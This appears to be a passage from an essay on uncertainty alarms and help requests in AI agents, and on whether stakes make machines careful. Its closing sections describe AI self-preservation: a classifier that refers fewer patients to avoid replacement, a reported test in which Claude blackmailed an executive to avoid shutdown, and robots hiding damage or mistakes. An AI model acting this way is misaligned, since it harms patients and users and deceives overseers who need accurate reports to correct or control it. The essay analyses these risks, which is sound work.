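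The agent could ask an expert program to take over when its probabilities for its next action suggested that it was unsure. This helped, but the agent mostly asked after it had passed the coin and reached the right-hand wall. It rarely asked at the coin, which was the unfamiliar part. Detectors that looked for unusual pictures did better. Asking at random did about as well as those detectors and clearly better than relying on the agent's uncertainty, probably because some of the random requests came early enough to matter.

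To find out what had gone wrong, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. One received the game's picture, and asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal representation of the picture, and asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. The agent's representation apparently left out the coin.

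This is a problem for the idea that stakes make a system pay attention. The agent earned a reward only by reaching the coin, yet it learned to ignore the coin because running right had always been enough to reach it. A machine with bodily needs could develop similar gaps. If a flat battery were the only thing that ever harmed a nursing robot, the robot might learn very little about changes that hurt patients but don't affect its battery.

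A larger comparison, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), found no reliable method for deciding when to hand over control. It tested 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks, and each request for help reduced the score. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random with a well-chosen frequency beat more complicated methods in several. Methods based on the agent's confidence did significantly better than an out-of-distribution detector in 10 of the 19 environments.

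In 10 environments, a controller that had practised in the test conditions with the expert did much better than the best ordinary method. A system can't practise for an unfamiliar situation this way, so the result shows how much better an alarm could be but doesn't provide a way to build one.

In all these experiments, the expert took over whenever the signal crossed the threshold. The agents failed because the signal was poor, and giving them something to lose would not have directly corrected the signal. Language models can also fail when the signal is usable but doesn't change the answer. One likely reason is that engineers wrote the rule that stops the robots, while a language model has to learn when to decline, often under scoring that rewards guessing. If a system has to learn the response, training probably does need to penalize errors. But KnowNo's planner was also a language model,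 and a rule outside the model made it stop.

The best reply in favour of stakes is that an outside rule works only where someone has put one. KnowNo checks the robot's choice of a next step, but not what happens while the arm is moving. A system with its own reason to avoid errors might be careful even where nobody thought to add a check. This is plausible, but testing it would require putting two systems with the same alarm in a situation the alarm's designers did not plan for, with only one system losing something when it is wrong. The experiment with the homeostatic network did not isolate the effect of such losses during use.

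### What a lasting state could add

Most of the alarms above compare one score with one threshold and then reset. A person's anxiety lasts for a while and affects what she notices, how she moves and what she is willing to try. A similarly lasting state could be useful to a machine even if nothing were at stake for the machine.

Suppose a robot asks for help whenever its uncertainty score goes above 0.5. It won't ask if it gets a score of 0.4 ten times in a row, although this may be a sign that something is wrong. Now suppose it keeps a record $c$, which retains 80% of its value at each step and adds the new score $s$:

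$$c_t = 0.8\,c_{t-1} + s_t$$

On routine steps, which score 0.1, the record settles at 0.5. If the robot's threshold for asking is 1.2, three scores of 0.4 in a row are enough to make it ask, because they raise the record from 0.5 to 0.8, 1.04 and then 1.23. A single score of 0.7 raises the record from 0.5 to only 1.1.

The record also makes the alarm more sensitive for a while. After the alarm and one routine step, a score of 0.34 is enough to trigger it again, whereas it normally takes more than 0.8. This helps if trouble tends to continue, but it can hurt if the trouble has passed. The homeostatic network, for example, kept its learning rate high after the labels had stopped changing, which reduced its accuracy.

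*INSIGHT* (2025) provides some evidence that an alarm works better with a history of scores than with separate ones. It describes a system that uses the probabilities a robot's model gives to each small piece of its output to predict when the robot needs help. These probabilities were most useful when a second network analysed how they changed over time. The history affected only the request for help, so a state that changed the robot's attention, speed and learning all at once would need its own test.

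A lasting state might also determine which goal comes first. Solms and colleagues' agent prioritises one need at a time and handles the others through fixed routines. The robots above had one task at a time, so they provide little evidence about this. A hospital robot might have to choose between delivering medicine, recharging and getting help for a patient who has fallen. A one-off alarm could stop the delivery, but the robot would also need something to keep the patient as its priority until help arrived and then let the delivery continue. Danesh and colleagues' agents face part of this problem because they have to decide when to give control to the expert and when to take it back.

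Finally, surprise could change how much a system learns. Liu and colleagues' robot adds the expert's corrections to its store of demonstrations, so a request for help can improve later actions as well as the current one. It can do this after a single high score, without anything like a mood. A lasting state would be more useful when one surprise suggests that much of what the system has learned is out of date, as in Yu and Dayan's model of noradrenaline.

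### Noise, false alarms and self-preservation

The more influence an alarm has over a system, the more damage its mistakes can do. For example, some agents are rewarded for encountering things they can't predict, to encourage them to explore. Suppose one of these agents is in a maze with a television that shows random static. If the picture has 1,000 pixels, each equally likely to be black or white, every frame carries 1,000 bits of surprise, however long the agent has been watching. The corridors become predictable after a few visits, so the agent stays in front of the television. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

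The agent gets stuck because surprise doesn't distinguish randomness (aleatoric uncertainty) from what the agent could still learn (epistemic uncertainty). The static will stay unpredictable however long the agent watches it. One remedy is to reward the agent for what it expects to learn, as in the planning method Hodson and colleagues tested. Bodily needs would also help, since a hungry agent would eventually leave to find food. But an agent that valued learning could leave earlier, without being hungry.

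An agent that aims only to avoid surprise has the opposite problem, because it could achieve that aim very well by sitting in a dark, empty room. It needs another reason to leave, and an assigned task would work just as well as hunger.

False alarms are a more ordinary problem. In Ren and colleagues' sorting task, the uncalibrated rule would have asked for help on 87% of steps if given the same error target as KnowNo. KnowNo asked at least once in 92% of the sorting trials. When they replaced the kitchen robot's language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards some answer letters, KnowNo still met its target for choosing good plans, but the rate of requests rose from 67% to 86%. The guarantee depends on the person always answering correctly. Someone who gets a question at almost every step may stop reading the questions, and a lasting alarm could make this worse by keeping the robot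 cautious after the problem has gone.

Stakes bring a further risk, because a system that has something to lose may ask for help less often. In the earlier clinic, a wrong diagnosis cost 1 and a referral cost 0.1, so under the abstention rule the classifier referred every patient for whom its confidence was below 90%. Suppose the classifier now has a stake in staying in use. Each referral carries a 2% chance that the clinic will replace it, and it counts being replaced as a loss of 10. A referral then costs it

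$$0.1 + 0.02 \times 10 = 0.3$$

The classifier now refers patients only when its confidence is below 70%. If its confidence is 80%, the patient gets its diagnosis, although a referral would have been better for her.

Mistakes that harm people also don't always threaten the machine that makes them. A robot that puts a metal bowl in a microwave can ruin the microwave without being hurt itself. An engineer could tie the robot's survival to its owner's interests, for example by letting it recharge only when its owner is satisfied, but then the robot would have a reason to hide the damage. In the fictional test described earlier, Claude sometimes blackmailed an executive to avoid a shutdown, even though it had no body to protect. A real need to keep running could give a system more reason to do something similar.

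Engineers could penalise errors while a system is in use without threatening its survival. For example, a robot might have to move more slowly after each confirmed mistake until it had completed ten tasks correctly. It would then have a reason to avoid mistakes, but being switched off would not count as a loss. It could still gain by concealing its mistakes, so someone else would have to confirm them.
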